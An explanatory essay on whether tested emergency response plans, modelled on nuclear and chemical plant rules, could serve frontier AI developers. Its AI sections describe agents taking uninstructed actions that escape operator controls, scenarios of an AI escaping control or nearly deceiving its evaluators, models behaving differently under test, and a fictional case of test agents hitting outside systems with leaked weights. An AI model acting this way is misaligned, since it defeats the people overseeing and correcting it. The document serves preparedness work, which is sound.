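# Tested emergency response plans for frontier AI incidents, on the model of nuclear and chemical plants

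## What an emergency response plan contains and why plants must have one

An emergency response plan is a document in which an organisation sets out, before an accident, which conditions count as an emergency, who may act on them, whom those people must tell and what everyone will then do. US law requires nuclear power plants to have such plans and test them regularly, and European Union law requires the same of large chemical plants. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no comparable tradition, although their systems can fail across computer networks faster than people can step in. Whether tested plans would also work for AI depends partly on what a plan contains and partly on what makes plant operators maintain it.

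### The parts of a plan

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, obtained the emergency plan for the Edwin I. Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia through a freedom-of-information request and described it in *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*. Other US plants follow the same general framework.

Suppose a pipe breaks at a nuclear plant and the reactor starts to lose cooling water. Years earlier, planners settled the planning basis, which is the set of accidents the plan must handle, including their size and speed. For US reactors, this basis is used to define two planning zones, the areas for which officials prepare protective measures in advance. Under *§ 50.47 Emergency plans* of the Code of Federal Regulations, one zone generally extends about 10 miles (16 km) from the plant and covers exposure to a radioactive cloud. The other extends about 50 miles (80 km) and covers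 contaminated food.

In the control room, the falling water level crosses a trigger, an observable condition agreed in advance that requires someone to declare an emergency. Nuclear plants call this trigger an emergency action level and base it on readings from the plant's systems and on measured releases. The staff on shift then declare one of four emergency classes, which are, from least to most severe, unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. The class determines the extent of the response, so staff don't have to debate how serious the situation is.

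The plan also settles authority in advance. The operator must clearly define the duties of on-shift staff and keep enough people at the plant at all hours to begin the response. They notify state and local officials, using messages whose content planners have already worked out, and the officials warn the public. In *Emergency Planning* (1980), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a design objective that officials be able to complete the first public warning within 15 minutes of hearing from the plant.

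The plan then sets out protective actions, which reduce harm once an accident is under way. Around a reactor, the main ones are evacuation, sheltering indoors and taking potassium iodide tablets, which limit the thyroid's uptake of radioactive iodine. Planners have to estimate how long an evacuation would take, and they prepare separate measures for food in the wider zone. The plan also covers medical care for contaminated casualties, radiation limits for emergency workers, and how people will eventually return to the area.

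Every two years, the plant and the authorities around it rehearse the plan in an exercise. *Nuclear Power and Emergency Preparedness*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grades the state and local responders and the NRC grades the plant's owner. Between exercises, drills maintain particular skills. The operator must correct the deficiencies that exercises and drills expose, and the plan must assign responsibility for reviewing it.

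A chemical plant's plan has much the same structure. In the European Union, the governing law is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III. Plans are based on the major-accident scenarios in the operator's safety report, including domino effects, in which one accident sets off another. The operator must list, by name or position, the people who may start the emergency procedures and the person who coordinates the work on site. It must also describe how staff will be warned and what they should do in response. Operators and authorities must review and test their plans at least every three years, taking account of changes at the plant, new technical knowledge and lessons from responses to major accidents.

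Seveso III requires operators to put the plan into effect when a major accident happens, and also when an uncontrolled event could reasonably be expected to lead to one.

### On-site and off-site plans

In both industries, the operator writes an on-site plan for its own plant, and public authorities write an off-site plan for the people and places around it. Under Seveso III, the operator gives the authorities the information they need, and they have two years to produce their plan. In the United States, the NRC assesses a reactor's on-site plan and relies on FEMA's review of the state and local plans. Planning for American chemical plants is mainly off-site. Local committees write the plan, and the facilities must cooperate. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires these local plans to include evacuation plans with alternative traffic routes, and methods and schedules for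 exercising the plan.

State and local plans for a reactor emergency have to rely on the operator's information when officials choose their first measures, so an operator who reports late or wrongly misleads everyone who acts on the report. The operator also depends on state and local governments. When the NRC proposed its rule, some commenters complained that it in effect gave these governments a veto over nuclear plants, since a reactor could not run without their plans. Under the present regulation, the NRC may still license a plant if governments refuse to take part, provided that the operator has made a sustained, good-faith effort to involve them and that its own plan compensates well enough for their absence.

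A frontier developer can write the equivalent of an on-site plan now, but it is much less clear who would write the off-site plan for a model that runs in many countries.

### Why the law requires plans

Emergency plans limit harm once something has gone wrong. Sound design, careful siting and well-trained operators make accidents less likely, and nuclear regulation long relied mostly on this kind of prevention. After Three Mile Island, the NRC concluded that siting and engineered design needed to be reinforced by the ability to protect people during an accident.

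Each of the main legal duties followed a disaster.

- **Seveso, 1976.** A release of dioxin over this Italian town led to the first Seveso directive in 1982 and, after further accidents and amendments, to the current one in 2012, as Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, recounts in *The Seveso Directive 2012/18/EU* (2019).
- **Three Mile Island, 1979.** The reactor accident in Pennsylvania led to the NRC's rule of 1980, with the sixteen planning standards that § 50.47 contains today.
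- **Bhopal, 1984.** A leak of toxic gas in India prompted the US Congress to pass the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, according to the EPA's *What is EPCRA?*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency.
- **Chernobyl, 1986.** Five months after the reactor accident, governments adopted two treaties in Vienna, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) summarises: the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), on telling other states about releases that may cross a border, and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), on helping one another.

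The delay ranged from five months to six years. Seveso was one of several accidents behind the European law. When the European Commission (1979) proposed the first directive, it also cited Flixborough in 1974 and Beek in 1975.

The NRC enforces the American nuclear rule through licensing. It may not issue an initial operating licence for a power reactor without reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in an emergency. Under the 1980 rule, the owner of a running plant with serious deficiencies in its planning had four months to correct them before the NRC would decide whether to shut the reactor down. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to allow performance-based emergency planning, with more flexible zones, for all reactor types.

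However, a legal duty does not guarantee a tested plan. Seveso III covers more than 11,000 installations and requires public authorities, rather than companies, to test off-site plans. More than forty years after the first directive, the European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) still lists this testing among the remaining problems.

### What an accident means for AI

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Its weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act on its own. Developers test a new model internally before customers have access. After public release, customers usually send requests to servers the developer controls, so the developer can still monitor the requests and cut them off. Some developers instead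 release open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor or stop their use.

Three US agencies described the kind of accident at issue in October 2026, three months after an incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an AI control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The limits in question are those that define the agent's task or keep humans in oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. (The agencies write "SI control incident",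 for super intelligence.)

"Uninstructed" covers only actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. If an attacker hides commands in a text that the agent reads, and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the attack is not primarily a control incident. The source of a control incident is an AI system, and the target need not be a computer system or its information, as it is in a cybersecurity incident. The harm could be an unauthorised payment or the movement of a machine. A control incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

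A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. This is similar to the "uncontrolled event" that already requires European chemical operators to activate their emergency plans. The agencies likewise want developers to be able to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity when they detect a near-miss, and add that near-misses may reveal weaknesses in a developer's controls.

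A developer's emergency plan would have to cover more than these definitions do. A thief who steals the weights, or a customer who uses a model to attack a hospital, could cause a grave emergency without any control incident.

US rules let a reactor operator load fuel and run at up to 5 percent of rated power during testing before anyone has reviewed the off-site plans. A frontier developer cannot count on a similarly safe test phase, because an agent can act outside its permitted limits before its developer has released anything. The October guidance is therefore mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

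Several of the guidance's ten practices resemble parts of a plant's plan. The agencies want developers to set criteria and severity scores for incidents, write down how they would respond to defined scenarios, run drills, and notify the government. The practices are all voluntary, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

### Company frameworks and the neglect of response

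Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, which contain a kind of trigger. Typically a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. It also commits to halting work or withholding release if those safeguards are not in place. The company uses this threshold to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need better protection, whereas a control room uses an emergency action level to recognize that protection is failing now.

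In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the frameworks concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha credits the companies with clear internal triggers, firm commitments to halt and named decision-making bodies. But each framework focuses on its own company and treats each hazard separately. One of Mengesha's test cases is a model that copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous the situation is. According to Mengesha, the current frameworks have no explicit trigger or response for this case. In a crisis, companies and officials would be having the critical conversations for the first time.

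Mengesha's explanation is economic. A company that prepares a coordinated response bears the cost, while the benefit spreads across society. Precise triggers also limit a company's freedom to act, and badly set ones cause false alarms that reduce trust. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a common set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do and what resources it would commit.

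The diagnosis is persuasive for published frameworks, although companies may well have internal response procedures that outsiders never see. The remedy is more doubtful. Mengesha suggests that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially, and adds incentives such as bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger. By contrast, the NRC wanted assurance that people could carry out a plan as well as file it, and could refuse a plant a licence without that assurance.

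Writers who look to nuclear power for lessons about AI have also paid little attention to emergency planning. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works of this kind. Their authors have used the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency and uranium controls as a model for controlling advanced chips, and have also drawn on arms control treaties and deterrence theory. A newer group draws on domestic safety regulation, including liability law and the reporting of accidents and near-misses. Some in this group want a regulator with a mandate for incident response, which is about as close as the review comes to emergency plans.

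Hatz defends such comparisons even where the two fields differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. One difference that directly affects emergency plans is that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Planners can draw a ten-mile circle around Hatch because the reactor stays where it is. Once a developer has published a model's weights, there may be thousands of copies, and the developer cannot turn them off.

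## Choosing the accidents to plan for

The ten-mile circle around Hatch dates back to 1978. State officials had asked the federal government to name the most severe accident they should plan for. In NUREG-0396, a task force of the NRC and the EPA declined to name one, because accidents differ too much in what they release and how far it travels. The task force instead considered accidents ranging in severity from design-basis accidents, which engineers design a reactor to withstand, to core melts, in which the fuel overheats and much of its radioactivity may escape.

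### How the nuclear zones got their size

For these accidents, the task force compared the dose a person would receive at increasing distances downwind with the EPA's protective action guides, the doses at which officials should act. The current guides call for evacuation or sheltering when people would otherwise receive 1 to 5 rem over four days, and officials normally act at the lower end. The guides use projected doses, so officials can act before anyone has been exposed. One rem (10 millisieverts) is about what an American receives from natural sources in three years.

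One reason not to act at a lower dose is that moving people also harms them, especially the old and the sick. In 2025 the NRC said it would consider a rule to ensure that protective actions in a general emergency are likely to do more good than harm, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*.

After the comparison, the task force settled on ten miles as a compromise. Beyond that distance, doses from design-basis accidents and most core melts would stay below the guides. Doses from the worst core melts could exceed the guides much farther out, but they would generally not be immediately life-threatening there. The task force also reasoned that detailed preparations within ten miles would give officials a base from which to extend the response if necessary.

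The task force set the food zone at 50 miles because it expected shifting winds to break up the plume and much of the material to settle within that distance. It judged that exceeding the food guides at 50 miles was about as likely as exceeding the evacuation guides at ten.

The planning basis also included timing. A release might begin half an hour to a day after an accident started, and the cloud would then take roughly one to four hours to travel ten miles.

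The NRC endorsed this approach as "appropriate and prudent". In a later presentation, it described the zone as a planning tool whose size reflects the consequences of a spectrum of accidents, tempered by their probability. Officials improvise any response needed outside the zone.

Critics object to the improvising. In March 2011 the NRC's chairman advised US citizens within 50 miles of the Fukushima reactors in Japan to leave. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, points out in its *Briefing Paper on Emergency Preparedness at U.S. Nuclear Reactors* that about 120 million Americans live that close to a nuclear plant, and only a small fraction of them live in a ten-mile zone. Its complaint is partly fair, but the task force never claimed that harm would stop at ten miles. The disagreement is over whether officials can extend a response quickly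 enough, which depends on how much warning they get.

Fixed distances made sense for large reactors of similar design. The NRC's older rule sets general distances and allows case-by-case zones only for gas-cooled reactors and those below 250 megawatts of thermal power. *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) added an alternative for other kinds, now § 50.160 of the federal regulations, which sets a dose threshold instead of a distance. The applicant calculates doses for a range of credible accidents. The zone then covers the area where people could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours and where they would need prompt measures prepared in advance. If that area lies entirely within the site boundary, the NRC does not require an off-site radiological plan.

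The NRC's July 2026 proposal would extend this choice to large reactors. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the agency to rewrite its regulations. The resulting package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, contains 17 measures by Power Magazine's count. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) published a schedule with the proposal due in February 2026 and the final rule on 23 November, so the proposal was four months late.

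On 22 October the NRC finalised a different rule, on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that this was the first major change to the reactor regulations under the order, so the 10- and 50-mile zones were still in force at that point. A copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still cites NUREG-0396 for the zones around power reactors.

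### Worst cases and likely cases at chemical plants

American chemical plants calculate a worst case under Part 68 of the EPA's regulations, using a method simple enough to do by hand. The operator assumes that the largest single vessel or pipe fails and loses its entire contents, and doesn't have to explain how this could happen or how likely it is.

Under the EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009), the operator assumes that a toxic gas escapes at ground level over ten minutes, in stable, night-like air with a wind of only 1.5 metres per second (3.4 mph), so that the cloud stays concentrated. The operator then looks up how far the cloud travels before it thins to the "endpoint". The EPA explains elsewhere that serious injury from a short exposure is no longer likely below this concentration. For chlorine, the endpoint is 0.0087 milligrams per litre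 of air, according to training slides from the California CUPA Training Conference (2020).

Take a one-ton cylinder, which holds 2,000 pounds (about 900 kg) of chlorine:

1. **Quantity.** All 2,000 pounds escape.
2. **Release rate.** 2,000 pounds divided by 10 minutes is 200 pounds per minute.
3. **Distance.** The EPA's chlorine table gives 3.0 miles in open country and 1.3 miles in a built-up area, where obstacles help to mix the gas with air.

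If the cylinder stands in a closed building that would survive the release, the operator may multiply the rate by 0.55. A 90-ton rail tank car that the plant uses for storage is at the other extreme.

| Chlorine release | Pounds per minute | Open country | Built-up area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ton cylinder, outdoors | 200 | 3.0 miles | 1.3 miles |
| One-ton cylinder, in a building | 110 | 2.2 miles | 0.9 miles |
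| 90-ton tank car, outdoors | 18,000 | more than 25 miles | 14 miles |

The tank car holds 90 times as much chlorine as the cylinder, but in a town its cloud reaches only about 11 times as far, because gas dilutes as it spreads. (Where a release rate falls between two lines of the EPA's table, the distance used here is from the nearest line.)

The worst-case calculation can include the building because it slows the gas passively, without anyone or anything having to act. It must leave out active safeguards, such as a valve that has to close. Operators can count these safeguards in the alternative scenario, a more likely accident that most covered plants must also analyse for each toxic substance. For this scenario, the operator chooses a plausible failure whose effects could still reach people off the site, and assumes ordinary weather with twice the worst-case wind speed.

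The difference can be large. The Chlorine Institute (2020), an industry body, lists how far downwind of a leaking one-ton cylinder emergency crews should protect people. The distances run from 0.1 mile in most daytime conditions to 0.6 mile on a night with little wind. The longest is a fifth of the EPA's worst-case distance in open country, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of figures serve different purposes.

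The EPA "strongly urges" communities not to rely on the worst case for emergency planning, and recommends the alternative scenarios as a more reasonable basis. The worst case is mainly useful for sorting plants. A plant whose worst case would reach no member of the public can qualify for the lightest set of requirements, and local planners can compare plants' worst cases to decide where to start.

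The EPA also acknowledges that its distance estimates are rough. For one release of 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide, its tables give 3.6 miles, while two computer models with the same assumptions give 2.2 and 2.7. There are almost no measurements from real accidents at the longest distances. Planners in the chemical industry work with estimates that could be off by half, which weakens the argument that AI accidents are too uncertain to plan for.

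### The accidents that AI rules name

Legislators and regulators have begun to list AI accidents as well. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the main texts. The longest list of catastrophic risks is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has four entries:

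- attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can't reliably direct an AI system or shut it down
- sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers cyberattacks, models that evade their developer's control, and help with such weapons. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, refers more generally to catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampered models. A separate Chinese framework adds weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control.

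The overlap is considerable, and a developer would have trouble explaining why its emergency plan left out weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. But these categories of harm are not a planning basis, because "a cyberattack" is about as vague as "a chlorine leak". To prepare, a planner needs the equivalent of "2,000 pounds in ten minutes", which is how many agents act on how many systems, and for how long before anybody notices.

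The lists give little such detail partly because, like the companies' own safety frameworks, they are mainly meant for prevention. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this priority and compare their proposals more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes. They also count an event as an AI catastrophe only if it causes dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. An emergency plan has to start at a much lower threshold, because the best time to stop agents that have just broken into five companies is before they hurt anyone.

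### From categories to scenarios

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three scenarios for the US government in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. In one, an AI system that speeds up its developer's research tenfold escapes human control. In another, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, users get around the safeguards of a public model to develop biological weapons. For each scenario, they asked how the government would detect the threat, how it would respond and where the gaps were.

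The loss-of-control scenario shows how a story can give planners details that a category lacks. The developer's tests indicate that the system can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it, but its behaviour looks harmless, and the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. Some employees are worried and don't know whom to call. Planners can use each of these details to identify something missing, such as a phone number. Wasil and colleagues chose their scenarios for plausibility and, like the EPA in its worst case, did not estimate probabilities. They also did not do the kind of calculations that the EPA's worst case involves.

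A year later, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, studied the same kind of accident in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). They define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response.

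Two findings by Somani and colleagues affect which accidents to plan for. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. A planning basis that assumes prompt detection would therefore leave out the most dangerous cases. Somani and colleagues also recommended that governments and developers agree on a shared definition. The three US agencies' guidance of October 2026 supplied one for the United States, but a definition does not set the size or speed of the accidents to plan for.

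Scenarios written by experts also depend on what the experts happen to think of. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that the developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. Safety engineers in aviation, rail and defence have such a method in STPA, short for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. It has four stages:

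1. List the losses that nobody is willing to accept, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw a map of who or what controls each part of the system, including people, teams and software, and what information comes back to them.
3. For every control action, ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short.
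4. Work out what could cause each of these failures.

An order to shut down a group of agents can go wrong in several ways. Staff might never give it, or give it too late. They might give it when nothing is wrong and cut off people who need the service. They might also switch the agents back on before anyone has found the cause. An emergency plan needs to address all of these failures, but participants in a workshop might well think only of the order never being given.

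Mylius applied STPA to an imagined company that uses an AI agent for its own research, and concluded that it can find causes that less structured methods may miss. There is also some evidence from practice, though not from frontier AI. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects. Had they found these earlier, they would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA gives planners a better list of accidents, but they still have to estimate how large each one would be and how fast it would grow.

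### Planning without a radius

AI planners may not be able to supply those numbers, because the harm from an AI incident doesn't necessarily shrink with distance. Nuclear planners could calculate how far from a plant the radiation dose would fall below 1 rem, and chlorine thins out as it travels. But a stolen password can work just as well at the tenth company as at the first, and a copy of a model's weights is as capable in another country as it was at home. Planners can't draw a perimeter around an incident either, since companies on different continents can be directly connected on a network. If so, a planning basis for AI would copy the form of nuclear planning without the physics that made it work.

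An AI incident plan could use a list of organizations where a nuclear plan uses a radius. An AI agent can't reach every computer equally easily, because it needs a route and then either permission or a flaw it can exploit. A developer can find out which outside services its test machines can contact, which suppliers run its servers and which customers would be in trouble if its service stopped. It can record a contact for each and agree with them on what they will do in an incident. The 50-mile zone in nuclear plans already works partly this way, because officials have to know which dairies are in it to keep contaminated milk off the market.

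A list of parties is a reasonable substitute for the perimeter. It will be incomplete, because capable agents may find routes their developer didn't know about, but the ten-mile zone is incomplete too. The task force's solution also applies here. Detailed preparations would cover the parties on the list, and the response would be able to expand to others.

The missing curve is a harder problem. A list identifies who may be affected, but not how badly or how soon. Time is probably the best available substitute for distance, especially the time between the agents' first uninstructed action and when someone notices it. A developer can measure this in tests, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour it knows how to stage. How fast the damage grows after that, and whether people can keep up, are separate questions for the design of the response.

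### A fictional developer's planning basis

Suppose a developer called Larkfield runs 1,000 agents in a test environment, where they work on software and security tasks. All of them reach the internet through one gateway. Larkfield also offers the same model to 3 million users through a public service on separate servers. Forty of its customers, including several hospitals, use the service for urgent work. One Saturday night, another company reports that someone is logging in to its systems from Larkfield's IP addresses. Larkfield's staff investigate and find that some of the test agents are acting on outside systems that nobody told them to touch.

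Larkfield and all its numbers are invented for illustration, and a real developer would have to derive its own from tests. Following the chemical method, Larkfield's planners have written down two versions of this accident:

| | Likely case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | 20 | 1,000 |
| Time before anyone notices | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Outside actions per agent | 1 per minute | 1 per minute |
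| Total outside actions | 1,200 | 720,000 |
| Outside organisations affected | 5 | 200 |
| Copies of the weights outside Larkfield | none | 1 |
| Safeguards that work | monitoring and gateway | passive barriers only |

The totals are calculated by multiplication, using 20 agents for 60 minutes in one case and 1,000 agents for 720 minutes in the other. The number of organisations affected is a guess, and the weakest entry in the table, because no reference table converts actions into victims as the EPA's table converts pounds per minute into miles.

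Larkfield prepares in detail for the likely case. Its list of affected parties has 54 entries: the 12 outside services that the test environment is allowed to contact, the company that hosts its servers, the 40 customers with urgent work and the national cybersecurity agency. The customers are listed because Larkfield might have to suspend the public service as a precaution, which could itself cause harm, as an evacuation does. In the likely case, the agents have reached five organisations. Three are on the list, but Larkfield has never dealt with the other two, so it also needs a way to find and warn organisations like these.

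The worst case tests whether the plan can be scaled up. Larkfield can't telephone 200 organisations on a Saturday night, so it would need someone else to pass on the warning. It also can't assume that stopping its own agents would end the accident, because one copy of the weights is already outside the company.

As with chlorine, the planners don't count active safeguards in the worst case. They assume that a monitoring program fails, because it has to detect a problem and then act. They can count a missing network cable, because it works without doing either. Under the same rule, dividing the hazard can make the worst case smaller. A plant that stores its chlorine in separate cylinders doesn't have to plan for the loss of a whole tank car. If Larkfield split its agents into ten environments of 100, with no connection between them, the worst case might fall to 100 agents and 72,000 actions.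 But if Larkfield built all ten from the same template, a flaw that let one group out would probably let out the other nine, and the planners should leave the figure at 1,000 agents.

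## Setting the triggers that declare an emergency

A planning basis specifies the size and duration of each accident, but the people on shift when an accident begins do not know either. They see a gauge reading, a log entry or a phone message, and they need triggers to determine whether there is an emergency and how serious it is.

The NRC requires nuclear plants' emergency plans to include a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels. Operators can build theirs from a template that the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, published in *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), usually called NEI 99-01. NEI (2024) revised the template, and the NRC (2025) endorsed the revision in September 2025. Plants choose when to switch to it. Southern Nuclear, which runs the Hatch plant, met the NRC in June 2025 to discuss the change,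 according to the NRC's *Summary of June 5, 2025, Observation Pre-Submittal Meeting* (2025).

### The four classes and the matrix

An unusual event, the lowest class, means that the plant's safety may be weakened. Declaring one readies the operations staff. An alert means that safety is substantially weakened, and emergency staff must be available in case things get worse. A site area emergency means that the plant has lost, or will probably lose, major functions that protect the public. The operator then staffs its response centres and sends out monitoring teams, and the people who would run an evacuation near the plant go to their posts. A general emergency means that the core is badly damaged or about to be, and that the containment building might fail. Declaring one starts the protective actions for the public.

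The scheme is a matrix with a column for each class and rows for different kinds of trouble, such as abnormal radiation, equipment failures, fires and attacks. Each cell holds an initiating condition, which describes what has gone wrong, and one or more action levels, which define when that condition is met. The row for alternating-current (AC) power in the 2024 revision runs as follows:

| Class | What has happened to the plant's AC power |
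|---|---|
| Unusual event | No power from outside the plant for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Only one power source left for the emergency circuits for 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | No AC power from any source for 15 minutes |
| General emergency | No AC power from any source, and signs of inadequate core cooling |

This row applies while the reactor is running or still hot. If the reactor is shut down and cold, a total loss of AC power is only an alert, because the large volumes of water available give staff more time. So the same reading can fall into different emergency classes depending on the plant's operating state.

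The NRC calls action levels "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers", and the template leaves blanks for each plant's own numbers. One action level for a site area emergency begins "Indicated voltage is less than (site-specific bus voltage value)". It applies when all the vital battery-backed circuits stay below that voltage for 15 minutes. If a plant has filled in 105 volts and every meter reads 103 for 15 minutes, the operator can declare the emergency without knowing what drained the batteries.

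Another trigger reads, in full, "Spent fuel pool level at (site-specific Level 3 description)". Used fuel is stored under water. At Level 3 the water still covers the fuel, but staff should no longer delay adding more. The operator reads the level from a type of gauge that the NRC ordered every plant to install after the Fukushima accident. Reaching Level 3 is a site area emergency, and failing to restore the level within an hour is a general emergency.

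NEI also warns against using an "off-scale high" reading as a trigger, since an operator may not be able to tell whether the reading is real or the instrument is broken.

### Declaring before anything escapes

Three barriers hold back the radioactive material in a reactor core: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. Any one intact barrier prevents a significant release, so the matrix bases the emergency level on how many are lost or might be lost. The operator declares an alert for the loss or potential loss of the cladding or the cooling system, a site area emergency for the loss or potential loss of any two barriers, and a general emergency for the loss of two barriers and the loss or potential loss of the third.

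An operator can declare the highest emergency class while the containment is still intact and nobody outside the plant has received a radiation dose. NEI explains that it is hard to predict whether the containment will last after severe core damage, so an intact containment is not a good enough reason to delay the declaration.

The early declaration gives the public authorities more time to act. The planning basis allows for a release as soon as half an hour after an accident starts. Taking fifteen minutes to declare an emergency and another fifteen to warn the public would use up that half hour before anyone had left home, even without counting the plant's call to officials.

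The scheme also has triggers based on radiation, partly to catch accidents that the barrier count misses, such as one in the fuel pool. Staff estimate the dose at the edge of the site using the actual weather. A dose above 10 millirem triggers an alert, above 100 a site area emergency, and above 1,000 a general emergency. Officials normally order an evacuation or sheltering at 1,000 millirem, or 1 rem. To allow a faster decision, engineers calculate in advance what a radiation monitor would read at each of these doses. This requires them to assume the weather and the mix of radioactive material, so NEI advises operators to use a dose estimate from real conditions whenever they have one.

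### The 15-minute rule

Operators must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. The clock starts when indications that a trigger has been crossed become available, even if no one has understood them yet. Operators may not treat the 15 minutes as a grace period for repairing the problem to avoid a declaration.

They do have to check that the indication is real, for example by comparing a second instrument or sending someone to look, but quickly enough to declare on time. Several other rules in the 2012 template keep the decision simple:

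- If operators see that they are about to cross a trigger, they declare as if they had already crossed it.
- If they have crossed several triggers, the highest class applies. Two alerts are still an alert.
- If a brief event is already over, they declare it anyway.

Each class also has a trigger for conditions the matrix leaves out. It allows the emergency director, the person in charge of the response, to declare an emergency of that class if they judge that conditions fit its general definition.

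Control-room operators are the first to use the matrix, when they have other critical tasks and little help. NEI accepts a wallboard version as long as it has everything needed to classify the emergency correctly.

### Triggers at chemical plants

American chemical plants have a much blunter trigger for reporting a leak. The law sets a reportable quantity for each hazardous substance, and a company that releases at least that much within 24 hours must notify the authorities. For chlorine, the quantity is 10 pounds (4.5 kg). The one-ton cylinder in the EPA's worst case, which loses 200 pounds a minute, would release that much in three seconds. The threshold is easy to apply, but crossing it doesn't show whether a leak is small or disastrous.

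Exposure guideline levels help with that by linking the concentration of a gas to its effects. The American Industrial Hygiene Association publishes Emergency Response Planning Guidelines (ERPGs) for exposures of one hour. A US federal advisory committee developed Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs), which cover five durations from ten minutes to eight hours and take account of more susceptible people. Both systems have three levels. For an hour's exposure to chlorine, in parts per million (ppm), they are:

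| Level | Likely effects above it | AEGL | ERPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discomfort or mild, passing effects | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Serious or lasting harm, or difficulty escaping | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Danger to life | 20 | 20 |

The EPA's chlorine endpoint is about 3 ppm, the second ERPG level. The second AEGL for chlorine depends on the length of exposure, falling from 2.8 ppm for ten minutes to 0.71 ppm for eight hours.

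These levels describe the air people breathe, whereas most nuclear triggers describe the plant. Chemical responders can still warn people before the gas reaches them, by estimating the release rate and calculating where the cloud will exceed level 2.

### Declaring too late and declaring for nothing

A late declaration leaves people less time to get away. An unnecessary one can also do harm, because evacuations injure people, and residents who have experienced several false alarms may react more slowly to a real emergency.

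The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the cost of failing to declare a real one and *F* the cost of declaring a false one. Declaring is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

Operators should declare an emergency at a probability of 1 percent if missing a real one would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and at 20 percent if it would do four times as much.

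The inequality helps explain why both industries use several emergency classes, although neither writes its triggers this way. Declaring an unusual event requires little more than some phone calls, so it makes sense to do so on weak evidence. Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*, a page for residents, describes both unusual events and alerts as no threat to public safety, which should also limit the disruption from declaring them. A general emergency can lead thousands of people to evacuate, and its triggers require much stronger signs of danger. The chemical scheme is similar, with a reporting trigger that is very easily met and exposure levels for more disruptive decisions.

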